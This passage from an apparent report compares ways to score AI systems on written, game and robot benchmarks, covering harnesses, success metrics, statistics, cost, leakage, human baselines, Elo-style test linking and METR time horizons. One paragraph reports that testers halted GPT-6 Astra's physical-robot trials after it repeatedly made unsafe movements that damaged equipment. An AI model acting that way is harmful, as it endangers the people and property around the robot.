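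| Change, added to those above | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting setup | 43.3% |
| Commands for gripper position, in shorter bursts | 58.3% |
| Highest reasoning effort | 65.0% |
| Sharper images (640 by 360 pixels instead of 224 by 126) | 83.3% |
| Several movements in one reply | 90.0% |
| A robot policy proposes each movement and Astra corrects it | 96.7% |

The same model more than doubled its success rate on the same tasks. A team of two models achieved the final figure, so reporting it as Astra's own score would be misleading.

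Some of the help is easy to overlook. In the starting setup, the model had to send joint angles, but it could use inverse kinematics, a standard calculation that finds the joint angles for a chosen gripper position. When Wu and colleagues didn't allow this, the success rate fell from 43.3% to 20.0%.

The improvements extended beyond the 20 RoboLab tasks. On all 120 tasks in that benchmark, the finished harness reached 83.3%, while another group's harness for Astra reached 57.1%. On a physical arm, the finished harness succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 for the starting setup.

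Which of these scores to use depends on the question. A buyer should test the complete system, including the robot policy, but a researcher who wants to know what the language model contributes needs runs with each aid removed, like those Wu and colleagues provide.

### What counts as success

RoboDojo reports both the share of tasks a system fully completes and a score that gives partial credit, and the two measures can rank systems differently. On its long tasks, the robot policy Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has a higher partial-credit score than another policy, OpenWAM-α (38.4 versus 34.9), but completes fewer tasks (23.7% versus 25.3%). A factory that needs finished work would prefer OpenWAM-α, while a developer might see more promise in Xiaomi-Robotics-1 because it gets further on average.

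Partial credit also depends on how designers divide a task. In the physical tests by Yuan and colleagues, a robot that moves test tubes between racks gets half a point for each tube it picks up and another half for each it inserts. A robot that picked up every tube but inserted none would get half the points without moving a single tube to the other rack. Astra's score of 80.5 out of 100 in those tests is a total of such points.

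LIBERO-Agent scores its short tasks much more strictly, counting a task as a success only if the model completes it in all three attempts. If a model succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will pass a task with probability $0.8^3$, or about 51%. A model that scores 80% on another benchmark could therefore be only as reliable as one that scores 51% on these tasks.

Ten of LIBERO-Agent's tasks test whether a model can identify an object, such as the heaviest of several that look the same, and then do something simple with it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, consistently identified the right object in nine of them but completed none reliably. It would score 90% on a test of recognition alone, compared with zero on the whole task.

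Home robots can also be scored by the share of working time in which they need no human help. Suppose a robot does ten chores of ten minutes each, and a person takes over for 30 seconds in every one. The robot has worked unaided 95% of the time but hasn't finished any chore by itself. If the person had instead spent all five minutes of help on one chore, the share would still be 95%, but the robot would have finished nine chores unaided.

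The share of time a robot needs help is useful for estimating how many robots one person could supervise, provided that they don't all need help at once, but it can't be compared with a success rate. To allow both the estimate and the comparison, testers can report the number of tasks finished without help, the number of interventions, and the total time the interventions took.

### How much a few trials can show

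GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts with a physical arm. That is 95%, but 20 attempts leave a good deal of doubt about the long-run rate. The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range of 85% to 105%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

$\dfrac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$

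Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.95$ and $n = 20$, the interval is $0.877 \pm 0.114$, or about 76% to 99%, so the arm might fail anywhere from about once in a hundred attempts to nearly once in four.

Comparisons between two models are less certain still. On the simulated humanoid, GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. If all the attempts are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is

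$0.18 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\dfrac{0.61 \times 0.39}{100} + \dfrac{0.43 \times 0.57}{100}}$

which runs from about 4 to 32 percentage points. Astra is probably the better model under these conditions, but its advantage could be slight or very large.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the 100 attempts are ten attempts at each of ten tasks. Astra succeeded every time at four tasks, and a tenth success at the toy piano is little help in predicting how it would do at a new task. In the extreme case, where a model always gets the same result on the same task, 100 attempts give no more information than ten. The interval would then run from about −25 to 61 points. A task-by-task comparison could narrow it, since both models took the same ten tasks. Ten more tasks would help predict performance on new tasks much more than ten more attempts at the old ones.

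Small samples can also produce patterns that aren't real. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts with medium reasoning effort, 51.7% with high and 65.0% with the highest setting. It would be odd if increasing the effort first lowered the success rate and then raised it. With 60 attempts, the Wilson interval for the medium-effort rate is about 46% to 70%, which includes both of the other rates.

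To estimate a success rate near 50% to within five points, testers need about 385 independent attempts. RoboDojo's physical platform ran 180 trials of one fast policy in 202 minutes, so 385 would take a little over seven hours. Astra and uni-robot-agent cost an average of $21.29 per attempt in simulation, so 385 attempts would cost about $8,200. When testers can't run enough attempts, reporting an uncertainty interval next to the score at least keeps readers from treating a small lead as real.

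### Time and cost

A time limit can determine which models succeed. LIBERO-Agent stops an attempt after 30 minutes. Astra averaged 11.5 minutes and the other six models averaged between 19 and 24, so the slower models may have failed some attempts only because they ran out of time. Time spent waiting for a company's busy server also counts toward the limit, though it is unrelated to the model's ability.

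Yuan and colleagues allowed three hours and recorded progress along the way. Astra reached an average score of 25 after 43 minutes, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next after 96 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash after 99. Astra's lead over the other two would have looked quite different with a one-hour limit.

The harness also affects speed. Uni-robot-agent lets the model plan its next movement while the arm is carrying out the previous one. In a test of five tasks, this shortened attempts by 5% to 74%, although each task ran only once with overlapping planning and once without it.

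Cost can also change which model ranks higher. Astra completed 46.67% of the RoboDojo tasks at $21.29 per attempt, or about $46 per completed task. Qwen completed 25% at $1.09 per attempt, or about $4.40 per completed task. Astra is more capable, but a user who can detect failures and retry would pay about a tenth as much per completed task with Qwen.

Written tests have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a model that reasons for longer usually costs more. A graph of score against time and cost is fairer than a single figure. Readers can then pick the limit that suits their purpose, such as serving a customer who is waiting for coffee or having a robot tidy a warehouse overnight.

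### Practice before the test

A ranking that combines all the RoboDojo tasks compares specialised policies trained on most of them with Astra, which gets no demonstrations for any. The policies train on 100 demonstrations of each of 34 tasks, but get none for the other eight, which test unfamiliar instructions. On precision tasks, which the policies have trained on, the best policy scores 28.3 and Astra scores 12.7 with RoboProbe. On the eight tasks without demonstrations, Astra scores 34.4 and no policy reaches 5. The difference in training doesn't explain the whole reversal, because language models are also good at understanding instructions.

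Examples shown just before an attempt are another kind of practice, and their effect is hard to predict. A video of a successful attempt raised Astra's result on LIBERO-Agent's long tasks from 36% to 66%. On RoboDojo, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that examples lowered Astra's success rate, from 22.9% of 340 attempts without an example to 17.9% with one in pictures and 12.9% with one in words. Their examples showed the same task with the objects in different places, so the model may have copied positions that no longer applied.

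Practice can also produce a skill that is narrower than the score suggests. In a separate test, Astra wrote a program for two simulated robot hands to play "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" on a piano. After 33 tries, the program scored 0.90 for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The same program scored 0.68 when the researchers moved the tune up by two semitones, so that the fingers had to reach different keys.

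Testers can make practice comparable by fixing the number of attempts and then scoring the system in scenes it hasn't seen, as Artificial Analysis does with its humanoid. They can also publish the system's score from before practice, so readers can distinguish what it already knew from what it learned.

### Robots, rooms and simulators

A robot's surroundings can affect its score more than the choice of model. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested policies in their standard simulated scenes and again with random backgrounds, lighting, objects and clutter. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's score fell from 22.0 to 1.6, and Spatial Forcing's fell from 21.3 to 7.0. The two scored about the same in the standard scenes, but Spatial Forcing scored more than four times as high in the changed ones.

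Two laboratories with different lamps and tables could easily disagree about which policy is better. RoboDojo fixes the positions of the robot arms, cameras and lights for its 18 physical tasks. Before each trial, an evaluator sees a picture of the required layout over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. Three people then score the recording without knowing which policy they are watching.

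Physical trials can be quite repeatable. When Chen, Chen and colleagues ran the whole test three times for each of three policies, the standard deviation of each policy's overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points. Individual tasks, with only ten trials per round, varied more. The overall variation was small partly because every round used the same layouts. It shows that another round would give a similar score, but not that the policy would do equally well in another kitchen.

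Simulation removes most of these differences but introduces the sim-to-real gap. RoboDojo's simulated and physical tasks are different, so subtracting one score from the other wouldn't measure the gap. Among ten policies tested both ways, InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth in simulation and second on the physical robots. Copying the physical scene in simulation, as in the cup and desk tests, gives a better estimate of the gap.

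Physical tests, unlike simulated ones, can also end for safety reasons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues stopped testing Astra on physical robots because it repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Of the 33 trials they kept, one was a complete success, but these trials are a selected sample and don't give a fair success rate. The same model scored 80.5 out of 100 on other physical tasks in tests by Yuan and colleagues, whose harness added depth sensors. The contrast still shows that "tested on a physical robot" means little without further details.

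In simulation, a violent movement lowers the score by at most a few points, but with a physical robot, testers may have to stop the attempt. If they discard the stopped attempts, the remaining ones make the system look safer and more successful than it is. Stopped attempts should count as failures, with any damage listed separately.

### Leaked tests

Models can memorise leaked answers to written questions, and developers can train on a robot benchmark's published scenes. Both problems are hard to rule out for a commercial model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say they could not determine whether Astra's training data included material about RoboDojo.

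A milder form of leakage occurs when researchers choose settings by their results on the test itself. Wu and colleagues chose each part of their harness by its results on 20 RoboLab tasks, and the finished harness had a success rate of at least 90% on those tasks. On the full set of 120 tasks, the rate was 83.3%. The extra tasks may be harder, but some drop is usual because the settings that score best on a small set do so partly by luck.

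Private questions, private games and hidden layouts all make it harder for developers to tune their systems to a test. RoboDojo bases its main scores on published layouts, so that others can repeat the test, and checks each official entry on hidden ones. A large difference between the two results would suggest that the developers had tuned their system to the published layouts. Hidden tests have to change eventually, because the company that runs a commercial model receives every question or image that testers send it.

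### Which people to compare with

People and models can usually take a written test the same way, by reading each question and answering it. On a robot test, human performance can be measured in several ways. People loading a dishwasher with their own hands, for example, have a sense of touch, ten fingers and decades of practice in their own bodies. Comparing a robot's score with theirs shows whether it could replace them, but is a poor measure of how well a model uses the robot it has.

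A person steering the same robot remotely is a closer comparison. In RoboDojo, three experts did this in simulation with virtual-reality equipment, under the same success rules and limits on attempt length as the policies. They completed 76.0% of the tasks overall, but only 64.0% of those that required precision. On the physical robots, experts controlled the robot by moving a matching pair of arms, which it copied, and they completed every trial.

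Nobody has shown that 100% is achievable on the simulated tasks, so Astra's 46.67% is better compared with the experts' 76% than with a perfect score. The experts did better on the physical tasks, which shows that the robots' motors and grippers were good enough for every one of those tasks and that a model's failures on them had other causes. Because the physical tasks were different from the simulated ones, the experts' better results don't show that simulation is harder to control.

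The experts each had more than 1,000 hours of practice with the simulated robot, or more than 1,500 with physical ones, and had helped record the demonstrations used to train the policies. Members of the public who had never seen the games set the baseline for ARC-AGI-3. Reaching "human level" therefore means matching a trained specialist on the robot test but a beginner on ARC-AGI-3.

Testers could measure both beginners and experts, giving them the same camera images as the model. The difference between their scores would show how much of the human score comes from practice with the controls. Results from people using their own hands belong in a separate column.

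### What a comparable report should state

Most of these difficulties become manageable if testers publish their conditions along with the score. Yuan and colleagues state most of what a reader needs to interpret Astra's higher score on RoboDojo, and the human baseline comes from the benchmark's designers:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | GPT-6 Astra, medium reasoning effort |
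| Harness and tools | uni-robot-agent, with movement and perception tools, code and a library of skills |
| Inputs | Camera images, calibration and the robot's own joint readings, without depth |
| Instructions | Official wording, with unclear rules clarified |
| Robot and scenes | Simulated two-armed robot, in standard and randomised scenes |
| Practice | No training on demonstrations of the tasks |
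| Success | 46.67% fully completed; 51.90 with partial credit |
| Attempts | 252, or six for each of 42 tasks |
| Uncertainty | Roughly four points either way, judging by another model |
| Time and cost | Up to 3 hours and an average of $21.29 per attempt |
| Human baseline | Expert remote operators, 76.03% fully completed |

For physical tests, the list should also include stopped trials, damage and every instance of human help. For all three kinds of test, testers should say which questions or scenes were public and whether they used any to choose settings.

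Recordings of the attempts are worth publishing too, because a success rate doesn't show where a system went wrong. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that only 5 of 64 benchmarks explicitly test whether a system can anticipate the effects of an action, and only 3 test whether it can tell if the action worked. Other researchers can check the recordings for both abilities afterwards. RoboDojo requires recordings for its verified results, along with the code and the trained model. Models that their developers keep private, such as OpenAI's Astra, can't meet the last requirement, so outsiders can repeat a test of Astra only while OpenAI still offers the same version.

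## Can the three kinds of test be put on one scale?

Publishing the conditions of a test makes its score easier to interpret, but it doesn't give different tests a common unit. In the Embodied Agent Arena, GPT-6 Astra answered 69.4% of the spatial questions and completed 41.8% of the manipulation tasks. Astra may be better at spatial reasoning than at handling objects, or the questions may have been easier. To find out, testers need a scale that accounts for difficulty.

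Evaluators can estimate the difficulty of different tests from the results of systems that took more than one of them, or from the time people need for each task. They can also compare a system directly with people, through percentiles or expert ratings, without estimating difficulty.

### Linking tests through the systems that took both

Exam boards have long had to compare scores from different exams. If one class averages 70% in an exam and another class averages 50% in a different exam, the second class may be weaker or its exam may be harder. The scores of pupils who sit both exams show how the exams differ in difficulty. *Test linking* uses such shared test-takers, or shared questions, to place different tests on one scale.

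A common model for this is

$\dfrac{P}{1-P} = 10^{(C-D)/400}$

Here $P$ is the probability that a system succeeds at a task, $C$ is the system's capability and $D$ is the task's difficulty. The left side is the odds of success. When capability equals difficulty, the odds are even. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of success. This is the *Elo scale* familiar from chess ratings, except that the opponent is a task instead of another player. (Playground's robot ratings use the same points but compare models with each other.)

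A gain of about 120 points doubles the odds of success, which raises the success rate from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%.

Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of the items on a written test and 10% of the tasks on a robot test. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 on the written test and 1 to 9 on the robot test. These odds differ by a factor of 81, so the robot test is about 763 points harder. Testers could then predict the robot score of a second system that has taken only the written test. If that system gets 99% on the written test, its odds are 99 to 1. Dividing by 81 gives odds of about 1.2 to 1 on the robot test, or a 55% success rate. The prediction works only if the 763-point gap is the same for both systems.

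### Forty-four robot policies on one scale

*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* applies this model to robot manipulation. The paper covers 44 systems released between December 2022 and October 2026: 41 specialised robot policies and three language-model agents. The systems were tested in 395,092 trials across four simulated benchmarks, LIBERO, SimplerEnv, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo.

The highest-rated policy, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, has a rating of 2078. RT-1, Google's predecessor to RT-2, has 1578. The difference of 500 points means that on any given task the newer policy's odds of success are

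$10^{500/400} \approx 17.8$

times as high. RT-1 succeeds about half the time at putting an apple in a drawer, a task at which the model predicts 95% for the newer policy. WALL-OSS-1.0-lite in turn scores about half marks for pouring balls into a vase, where RT-1 would be expected to score 5%.

RT-1 has results only on SimplerEnv, and WALL-OSS-1.0-lite has results only on RoboDojo. The comparison between these two policies depends on 25 other systems, which link the benchmarks because each was tested on at least two of them.

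To check whether the connections work, the researchers hid all of one policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results on other benchmarks. Across 61 combinations of policy and benchmark, the predicted average score was off by 6.8 points, compared with 11.9 points when using the other policies' average on the same tasks. When they hid two policies' results, the scale ranked the two correctly between 71% and 85% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

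Scores on one test predict scores on another much better when the tests are similar. LIBERO and SimplerEnv use one robot arm, while RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo use two. Results on RoboDojo predicted RoboTwin scores with an error of 8.3 points, against 18.5 for the simple average. Results on LIBERO predicted RoboTwin scores worse than the average did, with an error of 12.9 points against 10.1. If a difference in the number of arms can weaken prediction this much, a link between a robot test and a history exam needs its own evidence.

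Training for a particular benchmark causes some of the scale's largest prediction errors. OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, scored 97% on LIBERO after its developers tuned a version for that benchmark, but the scale predicted 58% from its results elsewhere. The full model therefore adds an offset to each system's general capability for each benchmark setting. In that model, OpenVLA-OFT's level on LIBERO is 657 points above its level on RoboDojo.

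The offsets make the model more realistic, but they require an assumption that nobody can check. The results would look the same whether LIBERO were an easy benchmark or every policy had a high offset on it, so the researchers assume that a panel of well-known policies has an average offset of zero on each setting. Their estimate that RoboDojo's median task is about 1,200 times as difficult as LIBERO's depends on this assumption. If developers had tuned the panel's policies more for LIBERO than for RoboDojo, part of that figure would reflect tuning.

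### How fast robot policies have improved

Putting every policy on one scale also let the researchers estimate the pace of progress. On average, ratings rose by 171 points a year, so the odds of success on a fixed task doubled about every eight and a half months. The best policy's rating rose by about 70 points a year until June 2026, and has risen at a rate of about 730 points a year since then.

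The acceleration also appears in the raw scores, so it can't come only from the model. On the version of RoboTwin with randomised scenes, the best score stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. The exact rate is less certain, because the recent figure depends on eight record-setting policies within about four months. If that pace continues, the best policy will succeed at least half the time on nine in ten RoboDojo tasks by about September 2027.

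A scale like this is better at ranking systems than at measuring the distances between them. Under several alternative settings, the policies stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98. But across 60 versions of the model, the estimated growth in a related overall score ranged from 54 to 203 points a year. A claim such as "progress has doubled in speed" depends on those distances, so it is less reliable than a claim that one policy is better than another.

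### Stitching written benchmarks together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a similar method for language models. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their formula is

$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$ describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A benchmark with tasks of similar difficulty has a steep slope, because a model that can do one of them needs only slightly more capability to do most of them.

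The formula alone doesn't fix the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, to zero and its slope to one. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4o's predicted score is 39% and GPT-5's is 79%.

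Linking works well even when a single test is too hard or too easy to separate models. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score about zero on a very hard mathematics test, and two strong models would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty connect the two extremes, so researchers can follow progress over several years. The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale because so few models do well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of those tests.

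They also say that no single number can fully describe a model's capability. Their formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and too high a score for several Claude models on GeoBench, which uses images. For Google's Gemini models, the errors tended to be in the opposite direction. They take this as weak evidence that the companies optimised their models for different skills.

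The research group Epoch AI now uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with different units. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. When only software engineering benchmarks are counted, Fable leads 167 to 164. The ranking therefore depends on which tests the scale includes, even when none of them involve robots.

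### Carrying the scale from questions to robots

The two projects use compatible mathematics. When the robotics researchers fitted a model in the style of Ho and colleagues to their data, it predicted hidden average scores about as well as their own model did, with an error of 6.4 points. The obstacle to a joint scale has been a lack of systems that can take both language and robot tests. A conventional robot policy can't answer written exam questions, and until 2026 few language models could control a robot well enough to score above zero.

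AGI-Elo, which several of the same robotics researchers published in 2025, rates AI models together with individual test items in vision, language and action. It uses one formula for all three areas, so the ratings look alike. But a rating of 2000 for recognising images and one of 2000 for driving would mean the same thing only if enough systems had done both tasks.

Language-model agents now supply those shared systems, so it is possible to check whether one number can cover both kinds of test. The Embodied Agent Arena gave the same agents spatial questions and manipulation tasks. If a single capability explained both results, the manipulation tasks should be harder than the questions by about the same number of Elo points for every agent. Applying the formula to the published scores gives these gaps:

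| Agent | Spatial questions | Manipulation | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 47.8% | 142 |
| Astra | 69.4% | 41.8% | 200 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 44.0% | 203 |
| Claude Fable | 62.0% | 24.7% | 279 |
| Qwen-27B | 48.0% | 11.0% | 349 |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 9.3% | 534 |

Chance could explain the differences among the first three agents, but not plausibly the difference between 142 and 534. Average scores also distort the gaps somewhat when a test mixes easy and hard tasks, but that is unlikely to produce a difference this large between two agents with almost the same score on the questions.

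Anyone who linked the two tests through Opus 5.5 alone would expect Qwen-Max to complete about 49% of the manipulation tasks, but it completed 9.3%. An offset for robot control would fix the fit. However, testers can estimate Qwen-Max's offset only by giving it the robot tasks, which they had hoped to avoid.

The same problem appears within a single robot benchmark. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* compares the three language-model agents' scores on each group of RoboDojo tasks with the scores their ratings predict. The agents scored 12 points higher than predicted on open-ended tasks and 4 points higher on memory tasks, but 7 points lower on precision and 9 points lower on long sequences of steps. For the specialised policies, the differences were all less than one point.

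Three agents are too few for a firm conclusion. Differences in training probably explain part of the pattern, because the policies had demonstrations for every group of tasks except the open-ended ones. Still, GPT-6 Astra is much stronger at some of the tasks than at others, which can't be seen from its overall rating of 1953, sixth among the 44 systems. The rating is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1857 to 2053.

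Neither scale includes physical robots. The robotics researchers suggest adding RoboDojo's physical tasks next, since some policies have been tested on both the simulated and the physical version. A joint scale with written tests could reasonably start with the language models in Playground's comparison of coding and robot scores, though that scale might fail for systems with other designs.

### Human time as a unit

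An estimated difficulty of 2078 is hard to interpret without a list of tasks near that level. The time a task takes people is easier to understand. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is how long people typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, usually in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then gives the AI system the same tasks and fits a curve to its results. In terms of odds, the curve is

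$\dfrac{P}{1-P} = e^{\,s \log_2 (h/t)}$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the system's time horizon and $s$ is a slope. The average slope on METR's own tasks was about 0.6, so the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task doubles in length. A system with a two-hour horizon would succeed at about 35% of four-hour tasks and 86% of 15-minute tasks.

This is the Elo model, except that METR assumes a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes people, rather than estimating difficulty from how systems did on the task. Each doubling of that time adds about 104 Elo points of difficulty at the average slope. Human completion times can then link two tests that have no test-takers in common, but only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

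A time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

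### Horizons in different domains

In July 2025, METR tested whether the unit works outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* uses nine existing benchmarks with published AI scores and some information about human times. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce that score. For self-driving cars, it used a separate method. The results varied widely:

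| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Pace of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not measured |

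The researchers treat each individual result as noisy, partly because many of the human times are estimates, but the spread is still informative. Models that could do a one-hour programming task half the time could manage only about a minute's work on a computer screen. In OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its designers examined. Clicking in the right place takes a person about a second, but a model that can't do it reliably may fail a task it otherwise understands.

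Time horizons can be misleading for video questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the trend continued, it would still correctly answer half the questions about a video more than 1,000 minutes long. That would be a poor reason to credit it with a 17-hour horizon, because a longer video doesn't necessarily require more steps of reasoning, and a person who can skip through it may need only a few minutes to answer.

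METR therefore checks the slope before it reports a horizon. If the slope is below 0.25 for more than half of the models, METR treats the link between human time and success as too weak to use. Testers who want to extend the unit to games or robots could apply the same rule.

### Why the unit has become less reliable

Even for software, a minute of human time doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

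The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Human time therefore shows the pace of progress on one set of tasks more reliably than the level a system has reached, but comparing a written test with a robot test requires the level.

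The original tasks are also nearly too easy to measure the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR described any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

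Some forecasters convert one scale into another to fill the gaps. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted METR's horizons well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. Their conversion gives GPT-5 about three hours, reasonably close to METR's measurement. But Naam (2026), a critic of these forecasts, compared horizons converted from the Epoch index with figures that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he reports that the converted horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The mismatch shows that an hour of benchmark work can be very different from an hour of office work, but not that METR measured its own tasks badly, because the companies' tasks are messier than METR's.

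### A movement that takes two seconds

Human completion time works even less well as a unit for robot tasks, because people almost instantly perform many movements that are difficult for robots. In the physical trials described earlier, GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, although a person needs just a few seconds for either task.

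Astra's odds of success were 19 to 1 for the block and 1 to 9 for the puzzle piece, a 171-fold difference. With METR's average slope of 0.6, a gap that large means the puzzle piece should take people about 380 times as long as the block. If the block takes two seconds, the puzzle piece should take nearly 13 minutes. Twenty attempts give only rough odds, but even the closest ends of the two 95% confidence intervals would require the puzzle piece to take about ten times as long. The slope could be much steeper for robot tasks than for software, and then a difference of a fraction of a second in the human time would change the estimated difficulty a great deal.

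Human movement time contains some information about precision, since Fitts's law predicts that people take longer to reach a narrower target. But halving the target's width adds only a fixed amount of time, usually a fraction of a second, whereas it may make a robot that was reliable fail nearly every time. Practice also hides the difficulty, because an adult has spent decades picking up objects and the two seconds leave out the years it took to learn the skill.

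For longer chores, it is harder to decide what counts as one task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, putting 20 plates in a dishwasher is closer to a ten-second task done 20 times than to a task of several minutes. But the plates aren't fully independent, because a badly placed one can block the next.

The unit also doesn't show how long the AI itself takes, which matters to anyone buying a robot. An AI agent with a one-hour horizon probably finishes a software task that takes a person an hour in much less time than that, but Astra took more than an hour to put a block in a box with a robot arm.

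Testers could improve the unit by timing people who operate the same robot remotely. The operator would have the same gripper and cameras as the model, so an awkward grasp would take longer than an easy one. Testers could then use METR's slope check to find out whether those times predict the model's failures. METR lists RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, among possible future experiments, but its comparison of domains contains no robot manipulation results.

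### Human percentiles

Reporting scores as percentiles avoids the question of how to measure difficulty. Google DeepMind's protocol would report what share of a representative group of adults a system beats. A system at the 70th percentile in both a vocabulary test and a dishwasher test does better than 70% of those adults at each, even though one is scored in words and the other in plates. The tests don't have to resemble each other, and no system has to take both.

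The method requires the same group of people, or two equally representative groups, to take every test under the same conditions as the machine. RoboDojo's three expert operators and the members of the public who played ARC-AGI-3 can't provide comparable percentiles.

Percentiles depend on how much people differ from one another, and people differ much less at everyday physical tasks than at mathematics. Suppose nearly all adults can put away between 97 and 100 plates out of 100 without dropping one. A robot that manages 96 and a robot that manages five both fall below the first percentile, though only the first might be useful in a restaurant. On a hard mathematics test, where adults score anywhere from 0 to 90%, a gain as large as the gap between these robots could move a model past most of the population.

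A low percentile in handling objects and a high one in mathematics would therefore show how unusual the machine is compared with people, but not how much engineering work remains in either area. Percentiles also can't separate systems at the top of the scale, because a model that beats every person in the sample gets the same percentile whether it wins narrowly or easily. Testers would need to report success rates as well.

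### Ratings by experts

Experts can judge whether work is good enough even when it has no right answer that a program can check and no obvious length of time that a person would take to do it. The OECD uses expert judgement to describe whole areas of ability, from language to manipulation, on five levels. But level 3 for language is equivalent to level 3 for manipulation only to the extent that two groups of experts set equivalent thresholds.

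Rating a system's actual work against a definite standard takes less guesswork. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and compared the results with what Epoch expects of its employees. None met the standard, not even the two that top Epoch's capabilities index. A high rating on a linked scale therefore doesn't guarantee that an employer would accept the system's work.

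An employer could judge a written report, a simulated warehouse shift and a cup of coffee made by a physical robot by asking whether each would be acceptable from a paid employee. This gives the three results a shared meaning, even if the tasks differ in difficulty. But the standard is only a threshold, so it doesn't measure how serious a failure is. A report that needs a minor correction and a robot that spills coffee on the floor may be equally unacceptable.

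The threshold also depends on the raters. A café owner may be stricter about coffee than a research manager is about reports, and either may judge a machine differently from a person. Testers can check for this by mixing in human work without saying who or what produced it. This is easy with written reports. With coffee, the raters could inspect the finished cup, but a recording of the work would show whether a robot made it.

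## Should the results be combined into one number?

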